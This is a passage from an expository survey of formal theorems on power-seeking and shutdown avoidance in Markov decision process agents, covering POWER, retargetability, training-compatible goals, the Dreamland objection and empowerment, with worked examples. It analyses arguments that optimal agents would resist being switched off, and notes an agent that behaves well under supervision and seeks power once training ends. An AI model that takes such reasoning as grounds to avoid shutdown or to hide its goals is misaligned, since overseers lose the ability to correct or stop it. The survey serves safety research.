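- The resources available from a region make possible a plan elsewhere whose gain exceeds the most that the agent could lose in that region.

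## Theorems about optimal behaviour in Markov decision processes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give their agent a utility function and ask when it would take resources from a region it does not care about. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) instead ask which actions in a Markov decision process would be best for most of the goals an agent could have. They prove that certain symmetries in an environment make it optimal, for most reward functions, to keep options open. These symmetries exist in many environments where someone can shut the agent down.

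### States, actions and rewards

In a university lecture on Markov decision processes, Machado uses the example of an agent moving through a maze. The states are the cells of the maze, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Most moves have only one possible result, but an agent in the mud puddle gets stuck there with probability 0.9. The agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving at the goal and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached its current cell.

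A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. We compare policies by adding up the rewards each would bring, giving later rewards less weight. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now counts as 0.9³ = 0.729. An optimal policy has the highest expected total from every state. When γ is close to 0, this total depends almost entirely on the next reward. As γ approaches 1, the average reward per step over the long run mostly determines which policy is best, and a reward that the agent collects only once makes hardly any difference.

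Turner and colleagues keep the states, actions and transitions fixed and vary the reward function, which in their model assigns a number to each state. In a small example, an agent in a start state has two actions, one leading to a hub and the other to a shutdown state. From the hub, the agent can move to any of three states, A, B and C. These three states and the shutdown state are permanent, meaning that an agent that enters one stays there forever. All six states have rewards, including the start state and the hub.

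### Options as visit distributions

To count an agent's options, we need to know what an option is. Turner and colleagues use visit distributions. A visit distribution records how much time the agent will spend in each state under some policy, with later visits discounted by γ:

f(π, s) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t × (the probability of being in each state at time t)

Here π is the policy and s is the state where the agent begins. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent begins at the hub. A policy of going to A gives the hub a weight of 1 and A a weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If the agent begins in the shutdown state, every policy gives that state a weight of 10. A policy's value is the sum of each state's weight times its reward. If the reward is 0.2 at the hub and 0.7 at A, going to A is worth 0.2 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.5.

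The environment determines which visit distributions are available from a state. This set is the same for every reward function, and the reward function only determines which of them is best. The hub has three available visit distributions and shutdown has one. Some visit distributions are never uniquely best for any reward function and discount rate, so they can be left out of most of the theorems. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two rooms or keep alternating between them, alternating is not a useful third option because it is never strictly better than settling in one of the rooms.

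### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from a philosophical account on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a Markov decision process, the highest value an agent can get from a state measures how well it can achieve one goal, and averaging this over many reward functions measures how well it can achieve a range of them. They make two adjustments to this average. They subtract the reward of the state the agent is already in, because it cannot do anything about that reward. They also rescale the result, because the total tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The measure is:

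POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy from state s, R(s) is the reward of s, and E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions.

In the example, let each state's reward be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent at the hub will go to whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward and collect that reward forever. Excluding the hub's own reward, the agent's total discounted reward is γ/(1 − γ) times the highest of the three. The scaling factor in POWER cancels the γ/(1 − γ), so POWER at the hub is the average of the highest of three uniform numbers, which is 3/4. At shutdown the agent can collect only the shutdown state's reward, so POWER is 1/2. Neither value depends on γ.

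One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. Power-seeking in this sense is always relative to an alternative. In the example, going to the hub seeks more POWER than shutting down.

Only moves that are hard to reverse can change a patient agent's POWER much. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. For a patient agent with γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

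POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If we were certain that the agent would get a reward of 1 at shutdown and 0 everywhere else, shutdown would have a POWER of 1 and the hub would have 0. Which actions are optimal depends on the distribution too, since an agent with that reward function does best by shutting down. A general claim about power-seeking therefore has to cover many distributions.

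### What "most reward functions" means

One way to make such a claim is to choose a reward distribution and calculate the probability that an action is optimal. If rewards are independent and uniform, an agent that maximizes average reward should go to the hub unless shutdown has the highest reward of the four permanent states, so going to the hub is optimal with probability 3/4. If only the next reward counts, the agent compares the hub's own reward with shutdown's, and the probability is 1/2.

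For discount rates in between, the hub action is at least as good as shutdown when

(1 − γ) × (the hub's reward) + γ × (the highest reward among A, B and C) ≥ (shutdown's reward).

Shutdown's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability that it falls below any number in that range equals that number. The probability that the hub action is optimal is therefore the average of the left-hand side, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.725.

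These figures require a choice of distribution, which Turner and colleagues avoid by counting permutations. They define the orbit of a reward function as the set of reward functions produced by rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action is optimal for most reward functions, in their sense, if in every orbit at least as many members strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative. They apply the same definition to comparisons of POWER and to orbits of probability distributions over reward functions.

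The reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state has six members in its orbit, one for each state that could have the 1. If the agent maximizes average reward, going to the hub is better under three of them and shutting down is better under one. The other two are ties, because they put the 1 on the start state or the hub, which the agent visits at most once. If the four permanent states all have different rewards, those rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and the highest is at A, B or C in 18 of them.

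This definition of "most" is weaker than the ordinary one, since an even split satisfies it. Turner and colleagues therefore add conditions under which the reverse claim is false. The count also does not give the probability that a real agent will have one of these reward functions, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others. We need the symmetry assumption to turn the count into an expectation. Under this assumption, swapping the values of any two outcomes gives an equally likely goal. Independent uniform rewards satisfy it because rearranging them leaves their distribution unchanged. The orbit of that distribution therefore has only one member, and a claim about most distributions in the orbit becomes a claim about that one.

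### Copies of a set of options

The resource model relied on option inclusion, which makes extra resources harmless whatever the agent's goal. The hub does not include the shutdown option, because an agent that goes there can never reach the shutdown state. Some reward functions make shutdown best, so no result favouring the hub can hold for every reward function.

Turner and colleagues use a weaker relation. One set of options contains a copy of another if we can turn every option in the second set into an option in the first by swapping some pairs of states. For example, swapping shutdown with A turns the option of staying in shutdown forever into the option of staying in A forever, which is available from the hub.

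The example shows why this is enough to prove a result about most reward functions. Suppose the agent maximizes average reward, shutdown has a reward of 8, and A, B and C have rewards of 5, 3 and 1. Shutdown is best. If we exchange the rewards of shutdown and A, then A has 8, shutdown has 5, and the hub action is best. The same exchange turns every reward function that strictly favours shutdown into one that favours the hub. It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because repeating the exchange restores the original. At least as many members of the orbit therefore favour the hub as strictly favour shutdown. More can favour the hub, because some members favour it both before and after the exchange, such as one with 8 at B, 5 at shutdown and less at A and C.

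### Results for every discount rate

Turner and colleagues prove that if the options at one state contain a copy of the undominated options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions over reward functions. This holds at every discount rate.

They prove a similar proposition about actions. Suppose that the agent's options after taking action a contain a copy of its options after taking action b. Then two conclusions follow, each with a further condition:

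- Action a seeks more POWER than b for most distributions, provided that an agent that takes b can never return, in any number of steps, to the state where it is choosing.
- Action a is optimal for most reward functions, provided that the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and b only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one.

For example, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would have fewer options if it broke the vase immediately, which suggests that optimal policies tend not to do so.

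Neither result covers the hub and shutdown, because a copy must preserve the timing of visits as well as the places visited. With γ = 0.9, going to the hub and then to A gives the start state a weight of 1, the hub 0.9 and A 8.1. Shutting down gives the start state a weight of 1 and shutdown 9. Exchanging states cannot turn a pattern with two states into one with three. The hub and shutdown also fail the condition for comparing POWER, because an agent at the hub must leave it to settle anywhere, while an agent in shutdown is already settled.

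In the example, the conclusion about optimal actions can be false when the condition fails. Let γ be 0.1, and let the six states have rewards of 0, 20, 40, 60, 97 and 100 in some order. The better action is then the one with the higher immediate reward, except when the hub has 100 and shutdown has 97. In that case, going to the hub is worth at most 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 on the scale used above, so shutdown is better. Shutdown has the higher reward in 15 of the 30 ways to assign rewards to these two states, and the exception makes 16, so shutdown is optimal for 384 of the 720 permutations, a small majority. With independent uniform rewards and the same γ, the hub action is still optimal with probability 0.525, so a result can hold for that distribution and fail for the permutations of a particular reward function.

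This affects how far the theorems support shutdown avoidance. The proposition also does not apply to the environment that Turner and colleagues use as their main illustration, because shutdown is one step away there and every other place where the agent could settle is two steps away. Thorstad nevertheless presents a similar comparison in that environment as if it held at every discount rate.

### Results for average reward

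The results that do cover the example are about agents that maximize average reward. Average reward depends only on the long run, so Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which give the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. The example has four such distributions, with all of the time spent in A, in B, in C or in shutdown. Time spent at the hub no longer counts, and the difference in timing disappears.

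They prove three results, which use the same idea of a copy:

- A state has at least as much POWER as another at γ = 1, for most distributions, if its recurrent state distributions contain a copy of the other's undominated ones.
- Average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger of two sets of recurrent state distributions, if the larger contains a copy of the smaller. The two sets must also have no states in common with any other undominated recurrent state distribution that the agent could choose.
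- Average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular state where the agent could stay forever, if it could instead stay forever in some other state. With at least two such alternatives, the reverse claim is false.

The hub and shutdown satisfy all these conditions. The hub has three recurrent state distributions and shutdown has one, and swapping shutdown with A gives the required copy. There are no other recurrent state distributions for the two sets to overlap with.

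The third result applies to A just as much as to shutdown. With independent uniform rewards, each of the four permanent states is the best place to end up with probability 1/4. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle at the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to stay at that exact spot forever, but they may well pass through it. Shutdown is different because an agent cannot leave a terminal state, so an agent that is to end up elsewhere must avoid it altogether.

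Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, without its usual scoring. If the player runs into a ghost on the left, the game enters a "game over" state and stays there. The player can reach thousands of other recurrent state distributions by going elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore make it average-optimal not to go left, although few of them resemble the game's own score. They extrapolate from such cases to a real agent and suggest that average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them if they physically could.

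Optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition, since an action can lead to more POWER and still be unlikely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. The state with more POWER gives access to every long-run outcome available from the other state, and to others. But for most reward functions the other route also reaches the best outcome, so going through the state with more POWER is a detour. The two measures can disagree because POWER averages how well the agent can do, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best. They agree at a fork where the actions lead to separate sets of recurrent state distributions and one set contains a copy of the other. Such forks seem fairly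 common where actions are irreversible, and the choice between the hub and shutdown is one of them.

The results for average reward carry over only partly to agents that discount the future slightly. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the same question about optimal actions to future work.

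The paper is also cautious about what the theorems imply for real systems. Most real tasks do not let the agent observe the whole state, learned policies are rarely optimal, and irregular randomness in an environment can destroy the exact copies that the proofs need. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, later extended the approach to agents that are not optimal. The claim that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents is a conjecture, and the paper has no theorem about when seeking POWER disempowers others. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner goes further and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This is still a claim about possible objectives, and designers do not choose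 among those at random. The original paper acknowledges this but adds that avoiding the bad ones may be hard.

### The Dreamland objection

The bias against shutdown arises because shutdown is one state and the alternatives are many. Thorstad considers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave but in which it can get from any state to any other in one step. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options elsewhere, and the theorems then imply that agents will tend to enter it.

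We can make the same change to the example by letting the second action lead to an entrance, and from there to any of ten permanent sleeping states. Ten of the thirteen permanent states are now sleeping states, so with independent uniform rewards, the probability that the hub action is optimal for an agent that maximizes average reward falls from 3/4 to 3/13. POWER at the entrance is 10/11, the average of the highest of ten uniform numbers, compared with 3/4 at the hub. The theorems support this reversed bias more strongly than the original one, because both actions now lead to permanent states in two steps and the results for every discount rate therefore apply.

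The reversal came from counting ten states where there had been one, and it required no change in how the sleeping machine affects the rest of the world. If a modeller is free to decide what counts as a separate state, it does not require a new machine either. For example, if the agent can choose how to leave its arm before it switches off, we could count one shutdown state or ten, one for each position of the arm. Similarly, treating A, B and C as one state would lower the probability for the hub action in the original example to 1/2. With m permanent states beyond the hub and n on the other side, the probability is m/(m + n), and the theorems do not determine m and n. The direction of the bias therefore depends on when we count two situations as the same state.

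Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. They could accept that agents would tend to enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger simply by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the sleeping states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this response. In the example, if all ten sleeping states must have the same reward, they count as one state, and the probability that sleeping is best goes back to 1/4. But the proof about permutations then no longer works in its original form, because exchanging the rewards of A and one sleeping state can give that state a different reward from the other nine, which is no longer allowed. In an earlier version of the objection, Thorstad adds that we would then need a substantive account of how agents evaluate states, and would lose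 most of the results.

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner answers a related objection that the "game over" state in Pac-Man is really an enormous number of states that look alike to us. He argues that a modeller cannot simply decide this, because the states are determined by how the environment works and by the engineers' choices about what information the agent receives and what actions it can take. If the agent receives the same input after every death of a certain kind, those deaths all lead to a single state. Turner accepts that if the agent's input did distinguish a huge number of such states, and reward functions could too, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

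This seems a good answer to the version in which only the description changes. If the agent's input does not include the position of its arm, we cannot count ten shutdown states. It does not answer Thorstad's version, in which the designers actually add states. It also makes the result depend on engineering details that may have little to do with power. The same post quotes an objection about a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the contents of the blog, every state has equal POWER. Turner can reply that whether the agent's input includes the blog is a matter of fact, but it would be strange if whether an agent had any reason to stay alive depended on a blog that nobody reads.

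A defender could also point out that Dreamland is not shutdown, because a machine that counts sheep is still running. A machine that is switched off receives no input and takes no actions, so there is plausibly only one such state from the agent's side. The objection shows that agents might accept a harmless kind of confinement, not that they would let us switch them off. Thorstad says much the same, and confinement might be enough for safety.

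Another possible reply is that an agent outside Dreamland could count sheep too. Suppose that the ten sleeping states differ only in the number stored in the agent's memory, and that the agent can store the same ten numbers in A, B and C. There are then thirty permanent states beyond the hub and ten sleeping states, so the hub action is optimal with probability 30/40, which is 3/4 again. This reply works when whatever distinguishes the sleeping states is also available elsewhere, but it fails if the agent has extra memory that works only in Dreamland. It also relies on the rule that we divide every part of the environment equally finely. The rule is reasonable, but it is an extra assumption that is not part of Turner and colleagues' theorems.

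The objection shows that a count of states is evidence about how real agents would behave only if the states differ in ways those agents could plausibly care about, but it does not show that the agents would let us shut them down.

### The assumptions of this derivation

The theorems rest on these assumptions about the agent and its environment:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can always tell which state it is in.
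- The next state depends only on the current state and action.
- Reward depends only on the state, and the agent's aim is to maximize either the discounted sum of rewards or their long-run average.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- One set of options contains an exact copy of another, and the further conditions of the relevant theorem hold.

The conclusion about shutdown also needs the following:

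- Shutdown is permanent, and the agent has several other ways to spend the long run.
- The agent maximizes average reward, unless the timing of its options also matches.
- The model counts shutdown as one state, or at least as fewer states than the alternatives.

The theorems only count permutations. To predict an agent's probable behaviour from them, we also need the symmetry assumption or some other reason to think that the agent's reward function is typical of its orbit.

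## Extensions to agents that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues chose optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalize "highly intelligent agents" and expected later work to extend the theory to learned policies. Two papers have since relaxed different assumptions. In one, the agent can choose by almost any rule that depends on its goal, while the other considers only goals that training could have produced.

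In an online discussion with Turner, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that the optimal case was worth studying. He argued that, in evolutionary terms, the optimal policy for a human would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproducing. Someone with those neurons would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, and that optimal behaviour is a simplified problem to solve first. Ngo answered that those proofs apply to algorithms that keep a table with an entry for every state, and hardly ever to the neural networks people use in practice. He also thought that an optimal policy was the wrong kind of simplification, because it is more like a cheat sheet than like skill at a task.

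Turner accepted that some conclusions about optimal agents are useless for predicting what real agents will do. For example, if the laws of physics gave unlimited power to anyone who performed a certain extremely complicated series of actions, performing it would be optimal for nearly every goal, but a real agent would have no way of finding it. He thought that avoiding shutdown was different, because even we can see that most goals go better if the agent keeps running, so a capable agent could see it too. This seems right, but the prediction then depends on what an agent can work out and how it acts on that, and the theorems about optimal policies don't cover either.

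### Retargetable decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the counting argument does not need optimality. They consider any decision rule that takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of choosing from a set of outcomes. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the rule picks something from set A. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some permutation φ redirects it in every case where it favours A:

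if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ).

Here φθ is the parameter that results from rearranging the values in θ. If θ is a utility function, this could mean swapping the utilities of shutdown and some other outcome.

A rule is n-retargetable if n different permutations all redirect it in this way. The rearranged parameters must be ones that the modeller allows, and two different permutations must never produce the same one. The main theorem is that in every orbit, meaning every set of permuted versions of one parameter,

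(the number of parameters that favour B) ≥ n × (the number that favour A).

The proof counts exchanges as before, except that each parameter favouring A now yields n different parameters that favour B. So at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit favours B, ignoring ties. Turner and colleagues had proved this for optimal choice with n = 1 and conjectured that a larger set of options would produce a stronger tendency. Turner and Tadepalli prove the conjecture. If going right gives an agent 500 copies of the options it has on the left, right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as left is.

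Some rules are not retargetable. An agent that always shuts down, whatever its parameter, is one example. But if B contains n copies of A, and the swaps leave the full set of available options unchanged, the theorem covers every rule whose choice depends only on the options' expected utilities. Some of these rules are quite unlike maximization:

- A Boltzmann-rational agent is more likely to choose better outcomes but sometimes chooses worse ones.
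- A quantilizer picks at random from some top fraction of its options.
- Another agent draws a few options at random and takes the best of them.
- A minimizer chooses whatever its utility function ranks lowest.

The minimizer qualifies because the share of permutations in which shutdown is the worst outcome is as small as the share in which it is the best. An agent can therefore show the tendency without being good at getting what it wants, as long as it can bring about whichever outcome its rule selects.

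### A satisficer with four outcomes

A satisficer picks at random among the options that are good enough. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, it gives equal probability to every option whose expected utility is at least a threshold t. One might hope that it is safer than a maximizer, since it does not require the best outcome.

Take the earlier example, in which one action leads through a hub to the permanent states A, B and C, and the other leads to shutdown. Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and A, B, C and shutdown have utilities of 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order. There are 24 possible orders. With a threshold of t = 5, the outcomes with utilities 10 and 6 are good enough. In 12 of the orders, shutdown is one of these, and the agent is equally likely to shut down or go to the hub. In the other 12, both lie beyond the hub, so the agent always goes there. The results for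 other thresholds are as follows.

| Threshold | Good-enough outcomes | Orders favouring the hub | Ties | Orders favouring shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

With t = 8, the satisficer behaves exactly like a maximizer. Averaged over the 24 orders, its probability of shutting down is 1/4 at every threshold in the table. A lower threshold lets the agent accept more outcomes, but three of the four outcomes still lie beyond the hub.

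This calculation assumes that the agent chooses among final outcomes. It could instead choose at random between its two actions, counting an action as good enough if it can lead to a good-enough outcome. With t = 0, both actions always qualify, and the agent shuts down half the time. Turner and Tadepalli draw the same distinction when they contrast turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination. Driving to a random destination takes considerable skill, because the driver must be able to reach any destination that might be picked. The satisficer in the theorem also needs considerable skill, even though it accepts any good-enough outcome.

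Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent chooses optimally, but keep the exact copies, the count of permutations and the agent's ability to reach any outcome it selects.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The paper's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of deadly traps and collects treasure. At the start the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that θ assigns rewards to these five actions and that the agent takes the one with the highest reward. For most permutations of these rewards, it will not go down, because there are four other actions. If going down were the only way to survive, the player would die under most permutations. Yet going down would be optimal for most reward functions over later outcomes.

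On its own, the main theorem therefore favours the larger set, whatever that set contains. It is a result about power only when θ ranks outcomes and an agent with more power can reach more of them. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying for this reason, and also less useful in practice.

They next consider an agent that wants the best possible screen after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, because there are other rooms to see and more combinations of points and items. An agent that plans perfectly therefore leaves the room under most reward functions. The strength of the tendency, n, is the number of final screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down. But some of these screens differ only in the score or the player's items, so the result depends on what counts as a separate outcome,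 as it did in the Dreamland objection.

The part about learning algorithms uses a reward that adds a fixed amount for each type of item the player holds at the end. DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, is too poor at exploring to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can redirect it. Now imagine an algorithm that can also explore three more rooms, where it could find a sword. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Exchanging the two rewards would send the agent out for the sword. (An agent that reliably found the best result would leave in either case, since it could end up with both items. The exchange matters only for an algorithm that sometimes misses this.)

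Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable because they discover more of the available outcomes. This is plausible, but the example is an argument about what algorithms would do. They did not test it by training agents on many permuted reward functions and counting how many left the room. They describe the step from leaving a room in a game to taking power from people as speculation.

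### Goals that are compatible with training

Retargetability does not show which goals an agent is likely to learn in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the goals that an agent could have learned in training.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" assumes that the agent learns a goal, meaning an internal representation of outcomes it favours and disfavours. The paper models this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the engineers used. A reward function belongs to the training-compatible goal set if, in every state that the agent visited during training, it ranks the trained agent's action highest. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits both wanting the coin and wanting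 to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead elsewhere. They assume that the shutdown state is also new and that the agent can no longer reach any state it visited in training. The rewards of these new states don't affect which actions were best in training, so a training-compatible goal stays training-compatible however we swap them.

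In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward of a recurrent state each time it returns there. Let V be the number of visits the agent can expect to make to such a state, with later visits discounted, on a scale where the single visit to shutdown counts as 1. Suppose V is more than 1 and shutdown, with reward r, is the best choice. If we swap the rewards of the two states, the recurrent state is worth V × r, which is more than r, and shutdown is worth less than r, so the agent no longer shuts down. The rewards of other states on the way cannot undo this, because the model has no negative rewards.

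If n recurrent states meet the condition, the agent will avoid shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals. In the example with the hub, the agent would reach A one step later than it would reach shutdown, so

V = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

This is more than 1 when γ is more than 0.5. The same holds for B and C, so n is 3 and the share is at least 3/4.

Krakovna and Kramar treat shutdown as a single reward rather than a state that keeps producing reward. That is partly why they can cover this choice, which Turner and colleagues' results for every discount rate could not.

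The assumption about negative rewards matters even more. When γ is 0.9, V is 9. If the hub's reward is 0 and the rewards of A, B, C and shutdown are 10, 6, 3 and 1 in any order, avoiding shutdown is best in all 24 orders. If those four rewards are negative instead, shutdown is best in 18 of the 24, because it ends the penalties. The agent stays on only when the reward for shutdown is −10, since it can then settle in the state with reward −1, for a total of −9. The theorem assumes that continuing to run never counts against the agent's goal. That may be true of many goals, but engineers sometimes penalize an agent for every step it takes, and a goal learned from such a reward might not satisfy the assumption.

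Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. This is the same symmetry assumption, restricted to rewards in unfamiliar states. Whether training leaves goals that symmetric is an empirical question. The assumption seems odd for CoinRun, where an agent that had learned to want the coin would presumably also want it in a new level, rather than value each new state independently.

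Krakovna and Kramar drop the assumption that every possible reward function is a candidate goal. They still assume finitely many states and an agent that chooses optimally, now for its learned goal. They also add assumptions: nonnegative rewards, a shutdown reward received only once, a sufficiently high γ and a complete break between training and the new situation. Tarsney argues that results with substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence. By that standard, Krakovna and Kramar's result is more realistic in one respect but less general in others. We also can't simply combine it with Turner and Tadepalli's result for satisficers, because the shutdown proof relies on the agent choosing optimally after the exchange.

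### Turner's later assessment

Turner eventually told Ngo that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that ignoring him had been a serious error that made Turner's work much less useful. Turner still thought the power-seeking theorems had interesting implications for an agent that plans with an internal utility function over outcomes as the agent represents them, rather than for the optimal policy for a reward function.

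Turner changed his mind because of what reward does in training. Reward changes a network's parameters and so affects how it generalizes, but it does not ensure that the network will try to maximize reward in new situations, a point that Turner and Tadepalli mention in a footnote. An optimal policy for the training reward may therefore not describe anything the agent is trying to do. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. He also argues that there is too little evidence that future language models will pose an existential risk if no one directs them toward large-scale tasks. In his 2022 dissertation, he had estimated a probability of about 70 per cent that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the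 field changed course.

Applying the theorems to an agent's internal planning helps Turner and Tadepalli's version most, because a planner can be retargetable without being optimal. We can then count the outcomes that the agent itself distinguishes, which is a more principled way to decide what counts as a separate state. But the agent has to plan in this way. Ngo raised the possibility that neural networks are good at learning to follow rules but bad at learning to pursue consequences. If so, agents trained on almost any reward function might do well without acquiring any convergent instrumental goals.

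*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-wrote, argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. An agent with such a goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, so it would get high reward and keep the goal. It would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over. This argument does not treat the agent's goal as a random draw, so it could hold even if the symmetry assumption is false. But it is much less exact than the theorems because it relies on a prediction about which goals training would strengthen.

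Recent papers describe the formal results cautiously. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the theorems about optimal policies do not prove that arbitrary learned policies or deployed systems will inevitably seek power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Turner and colleagues as well as Krakovna and Kramar, and treats it as an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

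### Partial observability and several agents

Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem does not assume that the environment is finite or that the agent observes its whole state. But applying the theorem requires finding suitable permutations, and they did not see how to do this for partially observable Markov decision processes with infinitely many states. They avoid part of the difficulty in *Montezuma's Revenge* by making reward depend on the screen, which the agent can see. Krakovna and Kramar assume a finite environment whose state the agent observes.

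Neither paper has a theorem about several agents with their own goals. This is a serious gap for claims about power over people, because other agents could respond to an attempt to gain power and change which outcomes it makes available. Tarsney's 2025 list of power-seeking theorems from the reinforcement learning literature contains four papers, the latest by Krakovna and Kramar. His own results come from decision theory and do not extend the Markov models to either case.

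## Empowerment as a measure of control

POWER measures how well an agent could do under many different reward functions, whereas empowerment measures control without reference to rewards or goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced it in *Empowerment* as a general-purpose utility function for animals and robots. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what its sensors later register. For example, someone who can only press buttons has no empowerment if all the buttons ring the same bell.

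### Control in bits

The definition of empowerment comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. The agent's actions correspond to the message sent, and its later sensor reading corresponds to the message received.

The entropy of an uncertain outcome, H, is the amount of uncertainty in bits. An outcome with k equally likely values has an entropy of log2 k, so a fair coin has 1 bit. The mutual information between the agent's actions A and the resulting state S is the amount of uncertainty about the state that disappears when one learns the actions:

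I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains. Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, and it is zero for an agent that always does the same thing. To measure what the agent could do, Klyubin and colleagues take the highest value that any mixture of actions would give, which information theorists call the capacity of a channel. The empowerment of a state s over n steps is therefore:

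Emp(s, n) = the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions of A

Here A is a sequence of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, and S is its sensor reading after the last action.

Suppose the agent can observe the state, and each sequence of actions has only one possible result. Knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the resulting state, so H(S | A) is 0 and the mutual information is H(S). H(S) is highest when the agent randomizes its actions so that every reachable state is equally likely. *Empowerment*, a review of the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), concludes that empowerment in such a world is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

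In the example with the hub and shutdown, an agent at the hub can reach A, B or C, so its empowerment is log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. In shutdown it can reach only one state, so its empowerment is log2 1, or 0. The horizon can change which state has more empowerment. In one step from the start state, the agent can reach the hub or shutdown, which gives the start state 1 bit, less than the hub. In two steps, it can reach any of the four permanent states, which gives the start state 2 bits, more than the hub.

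Noise reduces empowerment. Suppose that each of the hub's three actions leads to the intended state with probability 0.8 and to each of the other two with probability 0.1. By symmetry, the best mixture gives the three actions equal probability, so H(S) is still 1.58 bits. The uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known is −0.8 × log2 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 × log2 0.1 = 0.92 bits. Empowerment is the difference, 0.66 bits. If the actions did not affect the next state, empowerment would be 0, as it is in shutdown.

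### Boxes, mazes and sensors

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated empowerment for an agent on an endless square grid. At each step the agent could move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it was. It could reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment was log2 61 = 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box. When the box was fixed, it blocked some routes, and empowerment near it fell slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits. When the agent could push the box, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now affect the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent could not sense the pushable box, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere.

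In a maze of 100 cells, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells). Ten-step empowerment tended to be highest in the cells with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze.

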